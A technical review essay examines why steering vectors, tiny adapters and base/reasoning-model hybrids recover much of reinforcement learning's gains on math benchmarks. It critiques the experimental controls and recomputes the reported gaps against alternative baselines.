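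*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested many published models under common conditions, reports MATH500 scores of 64.6% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 83.9% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero version. Recovering 49% to 60% of a gap that size would raise the base model's score by 9 to 12 points.

In one example, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and its Open-Reasoner-Zero counterpart solves a problem that the base model alone gets wrong. The task is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answers 17. About 12% of the tokens were steered. The reasoning model was also processing the text when the hybrid wrote the values 8, −8 and 1, although the output looks like that of a base model prompted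 to check its work.

### What copying the reasoning model would score

Suppose the hybrid wrote the reasoning model's token at every disagreement instead of steering the base model. Where the two models agree, it already writes the token both rank first, so every token would be the reasoning model's top-ranked token given the text so far. The answer would be the same as the reasoning model's under greedy decoding. Apart from small differences in how the tests sample answers, this procedure would recover 100% of the gap without any contribution from the base model.

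The vectors are trained to make the reasoning model's next token more probable, so they push the hybrid towards producing the same tokens as the reasoning model. When the reasoning model is the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, it agrees with the base model on about 94% of the tokens in the hybrid's MATH500 answers. If steering produced the reasoning model's token at half of the disagreements, about 97% of the hybrid's tokens would match the reasoning model's most probable token.

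So a high score does not show which model is doing the reasoning. A vector could start a general kind of step, such as a check, and leave the base model to work out the content, or it could make the base model replace a wrong number with the right one where the two models' outputs differ.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers argued that 15 vectors hold too little information to produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems. This is true of the vectors alone, but the reasoning model makes a new choice at every disagreement. If 6% of the tokens in a 500-token answer are steered, the model makes 30 choices among 15 categories. These choices can carry up to 117 bits, compared with the 10 bits needed to specify a whole number below 1,000, and the positions of the steered tokens carry more.

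The vectors are unlikely to spell out answers in such a code, and the code would be unnecessary because each disagreement already shows that the reasoning model would not write the base model's most likely token. If the base model splits its probability almost evenly between 12 and 15, with 12 slightly more likely, almost any push away from 12 will produce 15.

Some fairly simple controls could distinguish between these possibilities. One is to replace steering with the base model's second most probable token at each disagreement. If that recovered most of the gap, the vectors would add little beyond knowing that the first choice was wrong. Another is to count how often the steered token matches the reasoning model's preferred token, separately for numbers and for words such as "check" or "next".

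The most direct test of the title's claim would be to replace the reasoning model with a small classifier trained to predict, from the base model's activations, when to steer and with which vector. If the hybrid still scored well, the ability to choose when to steer would be a small addition to the base model, as the title implies. Currently, that choice comes from a complete reasoning model of the same size. The reward-trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues don't require a reasoning model at inference time, so they are better evidence that a small change is enough, though they don't tie the gain to recognizable steps.

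### Closer guidance in the first version

The October 2025 version guided the base model more closely. At each token, it tried the chosen vector at several strengths and over several spans of preceding tokens, then kept the resulting token that the reasoning model considered most probable. For the smaller models, it tried ten strengths and five spans, giving 50 combinations. The researchers also ran these models with fewer options, which shows what difference the wider choice made. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

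| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid, fewer options | Hybrid, 50 options | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distilled | 66.2% | 64.8% | 68.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distilled | 27.8% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distilled | 59.1% | 69.4% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | – | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | – | 86.4% |

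Letting the reasoning model choose from more options raised the hybrid's score by 3.6 to 7.2 points. In the two smallest pairs, the hybrid with fewer options did worse than the base model alone. So some of the gain that the paper attributed to the base model's latent abilities came from the reasoning model picking the better continuation.

#### Random vectors and random categories

The first version also includes three ablations, all with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ on MATH500. In this version, the hybrid adds both a general vector and the category's vector.

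| What the hybrid adds | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and trained vectors, category chosen by the autoencoder | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector alone recovers 58% of the gap. Adding the right category vectors gains another 7.6 points, or 38 problems out of 500. Wrong or random ones add next to nothing, as a difference of one point is well within sampling error. The categories therefore carry useful information, but most of the gain doesn't depend on them.

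Venhoff and colleagues interpreted the run with random categories as evidence that timing is crucial. As they describe it, the run changed which vector the hybrid applied, so it is better evidence about the choice of vector than about timing. A test of timing would apply the right vectors at randomly chosen tokens. The reasoning model presumably also still set the steering strength in all of these runs, which would help explain why even random vectors did no harm.

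#### How the claims changed

The first version used distilled models and QwQ, but none of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap. That version concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and suggested that distillation works for the same reason, by teaching smaller models when to apply a strategy.

The 2026 version reaches the opposite conclusion, that distillation installs new mechanisms. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled pairs, which had recovered 58% and 57% on MATH500, now average 15% to 20% over the three tests. QwQ dropped from 91% on MATH500 to an average of about 20%. Part of the reason may be that the trained network for α replaced the reasoning model's choice among candidate tokens. But the researchers also changed the prompt and the way they trained the vectors, so the drop can't be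 attributed to any one change.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

The contrast between the two kinds of training is now the paper's main result. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the difference in recovery must come from the vectors, because the autoencoders found categories of similar quality in both kinds of reasoning model, and models of similar size have similar scores. They conclude that vectors for the distilled models fail because the base model lacks the behaviours those vectors are supposed to trigger.

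The premise that the scores are similar is doubtful. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists the scores DeepSeek reported for the distilled models. One can compare these with the figures from the Open-Reasoner-Zero developers.

| Size | Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 58.0% | 83.9% |
| 32B | MATH500 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
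| 32B | AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 72.6% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model is 26 points ahead, but it also started from a different, math-specialized base model. The 32-billion-parameter comparison is much better because both models started from Qwen2.5-32B and their MATH500 scores are close. But the distilled model is far ahead on the harder AIME problems. It evidently gained something in training that MATH500 hardly measures, and a small set of vectors may fail simply because there is more to reproduce.

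The distilled models also differ from their base models on more tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B, the hybrid steered 23% of the tokens on MATH500 for the distilled model and 12% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero model. Errors add up over a long answer. If, for illustration, each steered token had a 0.2% chance of ruining the solution, steering would ruin about 6% of answers with 30 steered tokens and about 60% of answers with 460. Equally good vectors could therefore recover very different amounts of the gain if one model's answers are longer and less like the base model's.

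Venhoff and colleagues present the training loss as a second, independent finding. The loss at the disagreements ended up much lower for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models than for the distilled ones, which they take to mean that the vectors work better in the base model. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the steered base model gives to the reasoning model's token. But it depends on where the base model started as well as on what the vector did:

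- If p is 30% before steering and the vector multiplies the odds by five, p rises to 68% and the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.38.
- If p is 1% and the vector multiplies the odds by the same factor, p rises to only 5% and the loss falls from 4.61 to 3.03.

The second vector has the same effect on the odds and lowers the loss by more, but its final loss is eight times as high. A model trained with reinforcement learning that stays close to its base model would produce the first pattern. The final loss and the gap recovered may therefore not be independent, since both could reflect how far apart the two models are.

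In the distilled pair with Qwen2.5-14B, two categories, restating the problem and metacognitive markers, account for 99% of the steered tokens on MATH500. The hybrid effectively used only two vectors, and a better set of categories might have helped.

These results fit a weaker conclusion, that a few kinds of correction give a base model most of the gains of reinforcement learning because the trained model still writes much like it. A distilled model has learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, and a few vectors can't imitate that. Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast in the weights, where one direction per matrix was enough for reinforcement learning but far from enough for ordinary distillation. It remains open whether the distilled model's extra differences are new abilities or only new writing habits. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on answers written by its own Open-Reasoner-Zero version, then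 building a hybrid for the result, would help answer this. High recovery would mean that the text a model learns from matters more than whether it learns by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

#### Checking the reasoning models' scores

The size of the gap depends on the reasoning model's score, and one of the reported scores looks wrong. The 2026 version gives the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model 93.4% on MATH500 with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek reports 83.9% for the same model. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measured 82.9% on MATH, averaged over 128 answers per question of up to 24,000 tokens each. A short limit should lower the score of a model that writes long answers, so a lenient grader or a longer limit than the one stated is a more likely explanation for the extra ten points.

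The discrepancy barely affects the main contrast. This pair recovered almost none of the gap, and that would still be true if the gap were smaller. DeepSeek's own scores for the larger distilled models are about 94%, so those models' scores could be overstated by at most about 6 points. If the base model scored 60%, a gain of 8 points would close 20% of the gap to a perfect score and 24% of the gap to 94%.

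In the first version, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models instead scored too low, at 85.7% and 86.0%, about 8 points below DeepSeek's figures. With those figures, the hybrids would have recovered about 44% of the gap in both cases instead of 58% and 57%. The base models' scores seem more reliable. Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% in one run and 63.4% in another, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 57.7% on MATH.

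### A backtracking direction in the base model

Other experiments focus on *backtracking*, where a model abandons its current approach and tries another. In June 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that distilled models, which already backtrack, can be made to do so more or less. They averaged a model's activations around backtracking sentences, subtracted its average activations over all the texts, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model was running. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way.

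Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the backtracking direction exists before training. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled model wrote reasoning on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Both models then read the same text, and the researchers computed a vector from each:

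v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation overall

The best place to take the activations was layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before the backtracking started, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. A vector from that point can reflect what leads up to the backtracking, not just the word "Wait".

The researchers then added each vector to each model and measured backtracking by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

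The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward, Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models share a representation. However, the distilled model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model and both read the same text, so vectors for many other features would probably be similar too. The steering result is more informative. Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem didn't reproduce it, and neither did random noise, although noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector at layer 10 didn't favor "wait" or "but", so the vector doesn't work by directly making those words more likely.

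It is less clear what the direction represents. It is present in much of the text, including passages with no backtracking, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Ward, Lin and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract and is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. For example, it might represent doubt about the previous step. A base model could need such a signal to predict human text, in which doubts often precede corrections, even if the signal doesn't make it backtrack in its own answers.

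On this account, the base model has the signal but does not respond to it, and distillation connects the two. That is hard to reconcile with the first version's claim that base models can already carry out the same reasoning behaviours when steered, and fits better with the 2026 version's claim that distillation adds mechanisms. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss cases where the base model backtracked using different words. No one has reported the same experiment on an Open-Reasoner-Zero model, where the 2026 version predicts that a backtracking vector would also work in the base model.

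## Why so small a change can be enough

Small adapters and steering vectors can recover much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model, and researchers have proposed several reasons why. A reward may carry so little information that a small adapter can store it. Training may change the model's choice of token at only a few positions, perhaps because the model learns from its own answers. Pre-training may also leave large models unusually easy to adjust.

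### How much information rewards carry

When a checker marks an answer right or wrong, it provides at most one bit of information about the task, however long the answer is. In SFT, every token of the solution is a target. Thinking Machines Lab expected rank-1 adapters to be enough for reinforcement learning because of this difference. In the policy gradient methods it studied, the gradient from one answer is

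G = S · A

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A is its advantage. S depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Anything G reveals about which answers are right must therefore come from A, which is a single number. If A can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits.

The lab's MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Each answer provides at most one bit, so the runs provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter has room for about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, which by the same count provide at most 5.3 million bits, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that model's results too.

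Unlike a rank-1 adapter, the 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues is too small to hold everything the rewards could convey. They trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems with 4 answers each and made 3 passes, so the rewards carried at most 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 bits. The adapter's 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, or 0.2% of that. If it works, most of the 90,000 bits must have been absent or unnecessary.

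Many rewards in training probably carry less than one bit of new information. A reward carries a full bit only if right and wrong answers are equally likely. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the reward carries 0.47 bits. Later rewards also often repeat information from earlier ones.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer rewards in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B and kept the 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers. They then trained a rank-32 adapter once on those 1,000 answers, making choices from right answers more likely and choices from wrong ones less likely. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 18.2% to 28.2%. Zeng and colleagues' version, trained with GRPO, averaged 28.7% after what Akgül and colleagues estimate were about 820,000 answers. The smaller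 experiment's 3,000 rewards carry at most 3,000 bits, plus a few more for choosing the settings. The upper limit on the information from rewards in a long run can therefore be hundreds of times what the gain requires.

#### Why supervised fine-tuning may need more room

Thinking Machines Lab estimates that language-model datasets contain about one bit per token. At that rate, memorizing 7,500 solutions of 200 tokens each would take 1.5 million bits, about 17 times the limit for the GSM8K rewards. The lab cautions that a model needs fewer bits than this to do well on new questions, and says it is still unclear how much capacity SFT needs.

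Morris and colleagues add that rewards help separate useful features from irrelevant ones. Suppose half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contain the phrase "let's see". Reinforcement learning raises the phrase's probability after right answers and lowers it after wrong ones, so the effects cancel on average. But SFT on a solution that contains the phrase always makes it more likely. They suggest that such irrelevant details use up the capacity of a tiny adapter, which would explain why, with 13 parameters, SFT gained only about half as much as reinforcement learning.

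Two other results fit this account. Liu and colleagues found that the effective rank of an adapter fell only when training penalized wrong answers. Akgül and colleagues repeated their training with only right answers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.8% to 39.8% on MATH500. It reached 50.2% when they included wrong answers.

But the comparison at 13 parameters changed the source of the solutions as well as the amount of information. The model had not written the solutions used for SFT, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on its own text might give different results.

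#### What counting bits leaves out

The number of bits in the training signal does not determine how many parameters a model needs to use it. One bit is enough to tell a model to answer in French instead of English. A single steering vector might be enough to make the switch if the model knows both languages, but a model that has never seen French will need a great many new weights to follow the same one-bit instruction.

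Bit counting also has trouble explaining the differences between model families. Models that rarely succeed get less information from their rewards, so by bit counting alone they should need smaller adapters. But in the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, the base models that rarely solved the training problems barely improved with only a few trained parameters, while Qwen improved much more.

A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 small training runs in which a learner had to memorize a random number. Learners that saw the number needed far fewer attempts than learners told only whether a guess was right. This supports the claim about information per attempt, but the runs did not test how many parameters either kind of learner needs.

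One bit per answer still adds up to millions of bits over a run as long as R1-Zero's, so the bit count does not imply that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the base model already has. Another post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that some people also use the argument to claim this.

### How few tokens change

It would be less surprising that a small weight change is enough if the trained model behaved almost like the base model. To measure how much the two differ, Akgül and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. They had the base model answer the MATH500 problems with greedy decoding and checked, at every token, which token was most probable under the trained version given the same text. When the two models' top tokens differed, they counted the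 change as a *reranking* if the trained version's token was among the base model's five most probable, and as a *shift* if it was not.

| Base model | Algorithm | Reranked | Shifted | Mean rank of new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

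The paper says that no shifts occurred, but its table shows a few. Still, when the preferred token changed, the new token was among the base model's top five 97% to 99% of the time. In the pair where the new tokens had an average rank of 2.14, at least 86% of them were the base model's second choice, because a new token must rank second or lower.

The changes also occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

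H = − Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. In the four pairs, the average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at reranked tokens as at unchanged ones.

Much of this pattern would appear after any small change to a model. Many tokens are almost determined by the preceding text, such as the rest of a half-written word or a number copied from the question, so a small random change would mostly alter the most likely token where two candidates were nearly tied. A useful control would add random changes of the same size to the weights and repeat the measurement.

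#### Correcting only those tokens

Next, the researchers let the base model write and replaced its token with the reinforcement-learned model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This matched the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy exactly in all four pairs. Greedy decoding guarantees this match, apart from the rare shifted tokens, because the resulting text is what the trained model would have written. The informative result is that a 500-token answer needed only 5 to 20 replacements.

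Inserting random alternative tokens from the base model's top 20 did no better than leaving the answer unchanged, and often did worse. This shows the choice of token matters, but random tokens are a weak comparison because many of them are mistakes. Given the ranks in the table, inserting the base model's second choice would be a much harder test.

Another experiment used only the base model's entropy to decide where to intervene. Whenever the entropy exceeded 1.2, about the uncertainty of choosing between three equally likely tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The method matched the trained model in the 7-billion-parameter GRPO pair, came close in the PPO pair and gave substantial gains in the other two. The trained model still picks every inserted token, so the method, which Akgül and colleagues call teacher-free, is independent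 of that model only in deciding where to intervene.

#### A small adapter that imitates the trained model

If the trained model differs from the base model at so few tokens, a small adapter might reproduce its behaviour. To test this, Akgül and colleagues had each reinforcement-learned model write answers to 100 randomly chosen problems and recorded its probabilities for the 64 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained a rank-32 adapter on the base model's attention matrices to match those probabilities. In all four pairs, the adapted model matched the reinforcement-learned one on both MATH500 and GSM8K. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models.

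Smaller adapters did nearly as well on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In this experiment, the base model scored 23.3% on MATH500 and the GRPO model scored 49.2%. A rank-32 adapter scored 49.5%, and a rank-8 adapter scored 48.7%. A rank-8 adapter on the attention output matrices alone, with 688,000 parameters, scored 48.2%, which closed 96% of the gap between the base and GRPO models.

These adapters were trained with a target for every token, which provides far more information than a reward. Their success shows that supervised training can work with a modest adapter when the text comes from a model closely related to the base model. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that ordinary SFT worked best with at least a million parameters, since the smallest adapter here was not far below that size and Akgül and colleagues did not try rank 1 or anything smaller.

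They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among paths the model already knows instead of teaching it new abilities. But choosing differently at a few points can require a lot of knowledge. A club chess player and a grandmaster might agree on most moves, and the few where they differ could depend on years of study. The distilled adapter is better evidence that the change is simple, because 100 problems were enough to learn a rule that works on new ones.

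### Training on the model's own answers

The small number of changed tokens may be a consequence of training on the model's own answers. According to *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model among the many that solve a task. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for new probabilities q and original probabilities p is

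KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, a short correct solution 30% of the time and a long correct solution 10% of the time. There are many ways to make it always right:

- Removing the wrong answer and keeping the ratio between the others gives 75% short and 25% long solutions, with a KL of 0.92.
- Training only on the long solution, as SFT might, gives 100% long solutions, with a KL of 2.30.

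*RL's Razor* proves that the first method always gives the closest set of probabilities that gives wrong answers zero probability. It also proves that policy gradient training converges to the closest solution the model can represent, but only under conditions that real transformers may not meet. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them.

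The smallest possible KL is −ln p, or −log₂ p in bits, where p is the model's original chance of being right. A model that is right 76% of the time needs to move by only 0.4 bits per answer, compared with 5.6 bits for one that is right 2% of the time. The KL for a whole answer is the sum of the expected KLs at its tokens. If 0.4 bits are spread over 200 tokens, most of the model's predictions can hardly change, and its preferred token will mostly change where two candidates were already close. This is the pattern Akgül and colleagues found.

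#### Tests of the principle

The main experiments used GRPO and SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Although GRPO had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, it preserved the model's results on unrelated tests much better than SFT did when the two methods reached similar scores on the new task.

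The researchers compared four methods on the science questions to find the reason. Two used the model's own answers: GRPO, and a simpler method that trains only on the correct ones. The other two used outside answers: SFT, and a preference method called SimPO that also learns from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting model and caused less forgetting. Penalizing wrong answers made little difference.

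A more direct test used a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it caused less when the researchers used the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions. SFT on labels from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning, so the source of the labels mattered more than the algorithm.

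The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related mechanism. SFT pushes the model to cover everything in the training text, even if that means changing the probabilities of a wide range of outputs. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and does not create this pressure.

#### From close outputs to small weight changes

These experiments measure how much the model's outputs change, and that is only loosely related to how many parameters need to be trained. Every method in *RL's Razor*, including reinforcement learning, produced full-rank updates, so a model's outputs can stay similar while its weights change in a complicated way. In the image classifier, the KL divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, while the best measure of weight change reached only 0.58.

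As Zhu and colleagues argue, closeness makes a small weight update more plausible, but even a tiny update can use thousands of directions. To explain why 256 parameters can be enough, one also has to show that some nearby solutions lie along the few directions the adapter can use.

### Intrinsic dimension

An older line of research deals with this question directly. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many random directions one needs to search to find a solution. They illustrate the idea with 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first 100 must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on for ten groups. There are only ten conditions, so one can move in 990 independent directions from any solution without breaking them. In general,

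D = d + s

where D is the number of parameters, s is the number of dimensions of the set of solutions, and d is the *intrinsic dimension*, which is 10 here.

Three-dimensional space illustrates why random directions can work. A random line almost always crosses a given plane but almost always misses a given line. Similarly, one needs to search fewer directions when the set of solutions is larger.

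For a neural network, one can't calculate d directly, so Li and colleagues estimate it by training:

1. Take the starting weights θ₀ and draw a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns.
2. Train only a vector v of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pv.
3. Repeat with larger values of d until the score reaches 90% of what full training achieves.

A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to recognize handwritten digits. The number of directions needed, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 networks for this task, even though their number of weights varied 24-fold, so extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same problem.

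#### Pre-trained models

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the test to models already trained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, reached the 90% threshold with 207 trained numbers on a task of recognizing paraphrases and with 774 on a much larger set of question pairs. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks.

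Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and repeated the test every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell steadily, although pre-training never used those tasks. Intrinsic dimension was also lower for easier tasks and generally lower for larger models. They see pre-training as learning to compress language tasks, so that a short description is enough to specify a new one.

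These numbers would be larger under a stricter test than the 90% threshold. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50%, a model at that threshold has only 76% of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing. But the directions were random, and better-chosen ones might need fewer parameters. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) looks for such directions in the path that weights follow during fine-tuning.

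TinyLoRA is close to a random-subspace test, since it also trains a few numbers that move the weights in fixed random directions, but it builds those directions from the main singular directions of each matrix. The older results predict that larger models should need fewer parameters, and Morris and colleagues found this years later with reinforcement learning. Their explanation is similar too. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and only the style of its output has to change, for example towards longer answers.

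Learning from rewards does not guarantee a low dimension. Li and colleagues also trained networks from random starting weights to play games. By their measure, keeping a pendulum upright was 100 times easier than recognizing digits, but playing the video game Pong from the screen image was about as hard as CIFAR-10, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. Pre-training is therefore probably a large part of why so few parameters are enough in language models.

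#### Existence and search

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For flat sets, as in the example of ten sums, this equals D − s. But for any bounded set, however large, it equals D, because a random plane of lower dimension always has some chance of missing the set. The paper therefore suggests looser definitions for practical use, such as requiring only a high probability of meeting the set or accepting solutions that are nearly as good.

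This matters for language models because training starts from a particular point, the pre-trained weights. A random line has a good chance of hitting a ball if it passes through a point just outside the ball, but will probably miss if that point is far away. Pre-training may help by bringing the weights close to a large region of good solutions.

Training may not find a solution even if one exists within the chosen directions. For example, GRPO did worse than Bayesian optimization on the smallest adapters. An intrinsic dimension estimated by training is therefore only an upper limit on the true value.

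### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. A model that learns from its own answers stays close to its starting point, so few of its decisions change. A low intrinsic dimension would then explain why a few random directions are enough to make those changes. The explanations differ mainly on why SFT needs larger adapters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the amount of detail in written solutions, and they assume that the model itself wrote those solutions. If the reason is instead that reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, SFT on the model's own correct answers should need no more parameters than reinforcement learning.

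Experiments so far disagree on whether training needs the model's wrong answers. In *RL's Razor*, training only on correct answers worked much like GRPO, but Akgül and colleagues lost about half of the gain when they left out the wrong ones. The results possibly differ because the first experiment sampled new answers throughout training, while the second sampled them once at the start. Neither used an adapter small enough for its capacity to be an obvious limit.

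A better test would be to repeat the four-way comparison from *RL's Razor* with adapters of 16 to 4,096 parameters, because the two accounts predict different results for two of the four methods.

| Training text | Wrong answers count against the model | Prediction if detail is the problem | Prediction if distance is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | Yes | Works with few parameters | Works with few parameters |
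| Model's own answers | No | Needs more | Works with few parameters |
| Another model's answers | Yes | Works with few parameters | Needs more |
| Another model's answers | No | Needs more | Needs more |

Testing the role of pre-training requires a different experiment, such as training the same tiny adapters on checkpoints from several stages of a model's pre-training. Each checkpoint would train on questions it answers correctly about 30% of the time, so the rewards would carry about the same amount of information at every stage and each model would have to change by about the same amount. If later checkpoints still needed fewer trained parameters, neither the information in the rewards nor the size of the required change could explain the difference.

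## Whether the recovered gain is reasoning or answer format

Part of a measured gain may come only from answering in a form that the grading program can read, a possibility these explanations leave out. An adapter or steering vector needs very little capacity to learn an answer format, so it could recover that part of the gain without improving reasoning.

### Recomputing the gap

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the clearest case. In the GSM8K experiment by Sinii and colleagues, it scores 0.63% before training because the checker accepts only box notation. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 68.5% for the same model with a four-shot prompt, which shows four solved examples before the question. From that baseline, steering adds 5.3 points instead of 73.2 and full reinforcement learning adds 10.4, so steering recovers 51% of the gain instead of 94%.

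Besides helping with the format, solved examples can encourage the model to write out its working and stop after the answer. The hybrid experiments of Venhoff and colleagues provide a second baseline for three of the models. They used a prompt containing only the question, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, so notation did not affect the grading.

| Starting model | Untrained score in the steering experiment | Alternative untrained score | Gap recovered, original | Gap recovered, recomputed |
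|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 68.5% (four-shot) | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 51.9% (bare prompt) | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 74.0% (bare prompt) | 88% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.1% | 45.6% (bare prompt) | 92% | 80% |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 70% of the steering gain disappears when measured against the bare-prompt baseline, and 93% against the four-shot one. Some of the remaining gain may reflect greater consistency, because Sinii and colleagues sampled their answers while Venhoff and colleagues used greedy decoding for the base models. More of the gain remains on MATH, where the untrained model scores 35.0% with the four-shot prompt and 39.1% with the bare prompt, and steering raises it to 51.4%.

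The recovered share can also be high when the total gain is small. On GSM8K, steering and full training both brought Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 87.2%. If the baseline is the 84.5% that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists for this model, steering recovered 100% of the gain, but the gain was only 2.7 points.

The same problem affects the hybrid experiments. In them, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 92.9% in its developers' four-shot test. Since a language model graded the answers, notation can hardly explain the 23-point difference. The model may have skipped its working or kept writing after the answer. The table shows the recomputed gap for the four pairs trained purely by reinforcement learning.

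| Base model | Base, bare prompt | Base, four-shot | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered, original | Gap recovered, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 47.0% | 83% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% | −6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.5% | 92.9% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% |

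The average falls from 84% to 37%, and the 32-billion-parameter hybrid's gain shrinks from 26.0 points to 2.6. A few solved examples in the prompt therefore produce most of the gain that steering produces on GSM8K. On MATH, however, the developers' four-shot scores are lower than the base scores in the hybrid experiments, so this comparison gives no reason to discount Qwen2.5-32B's rise from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH500.

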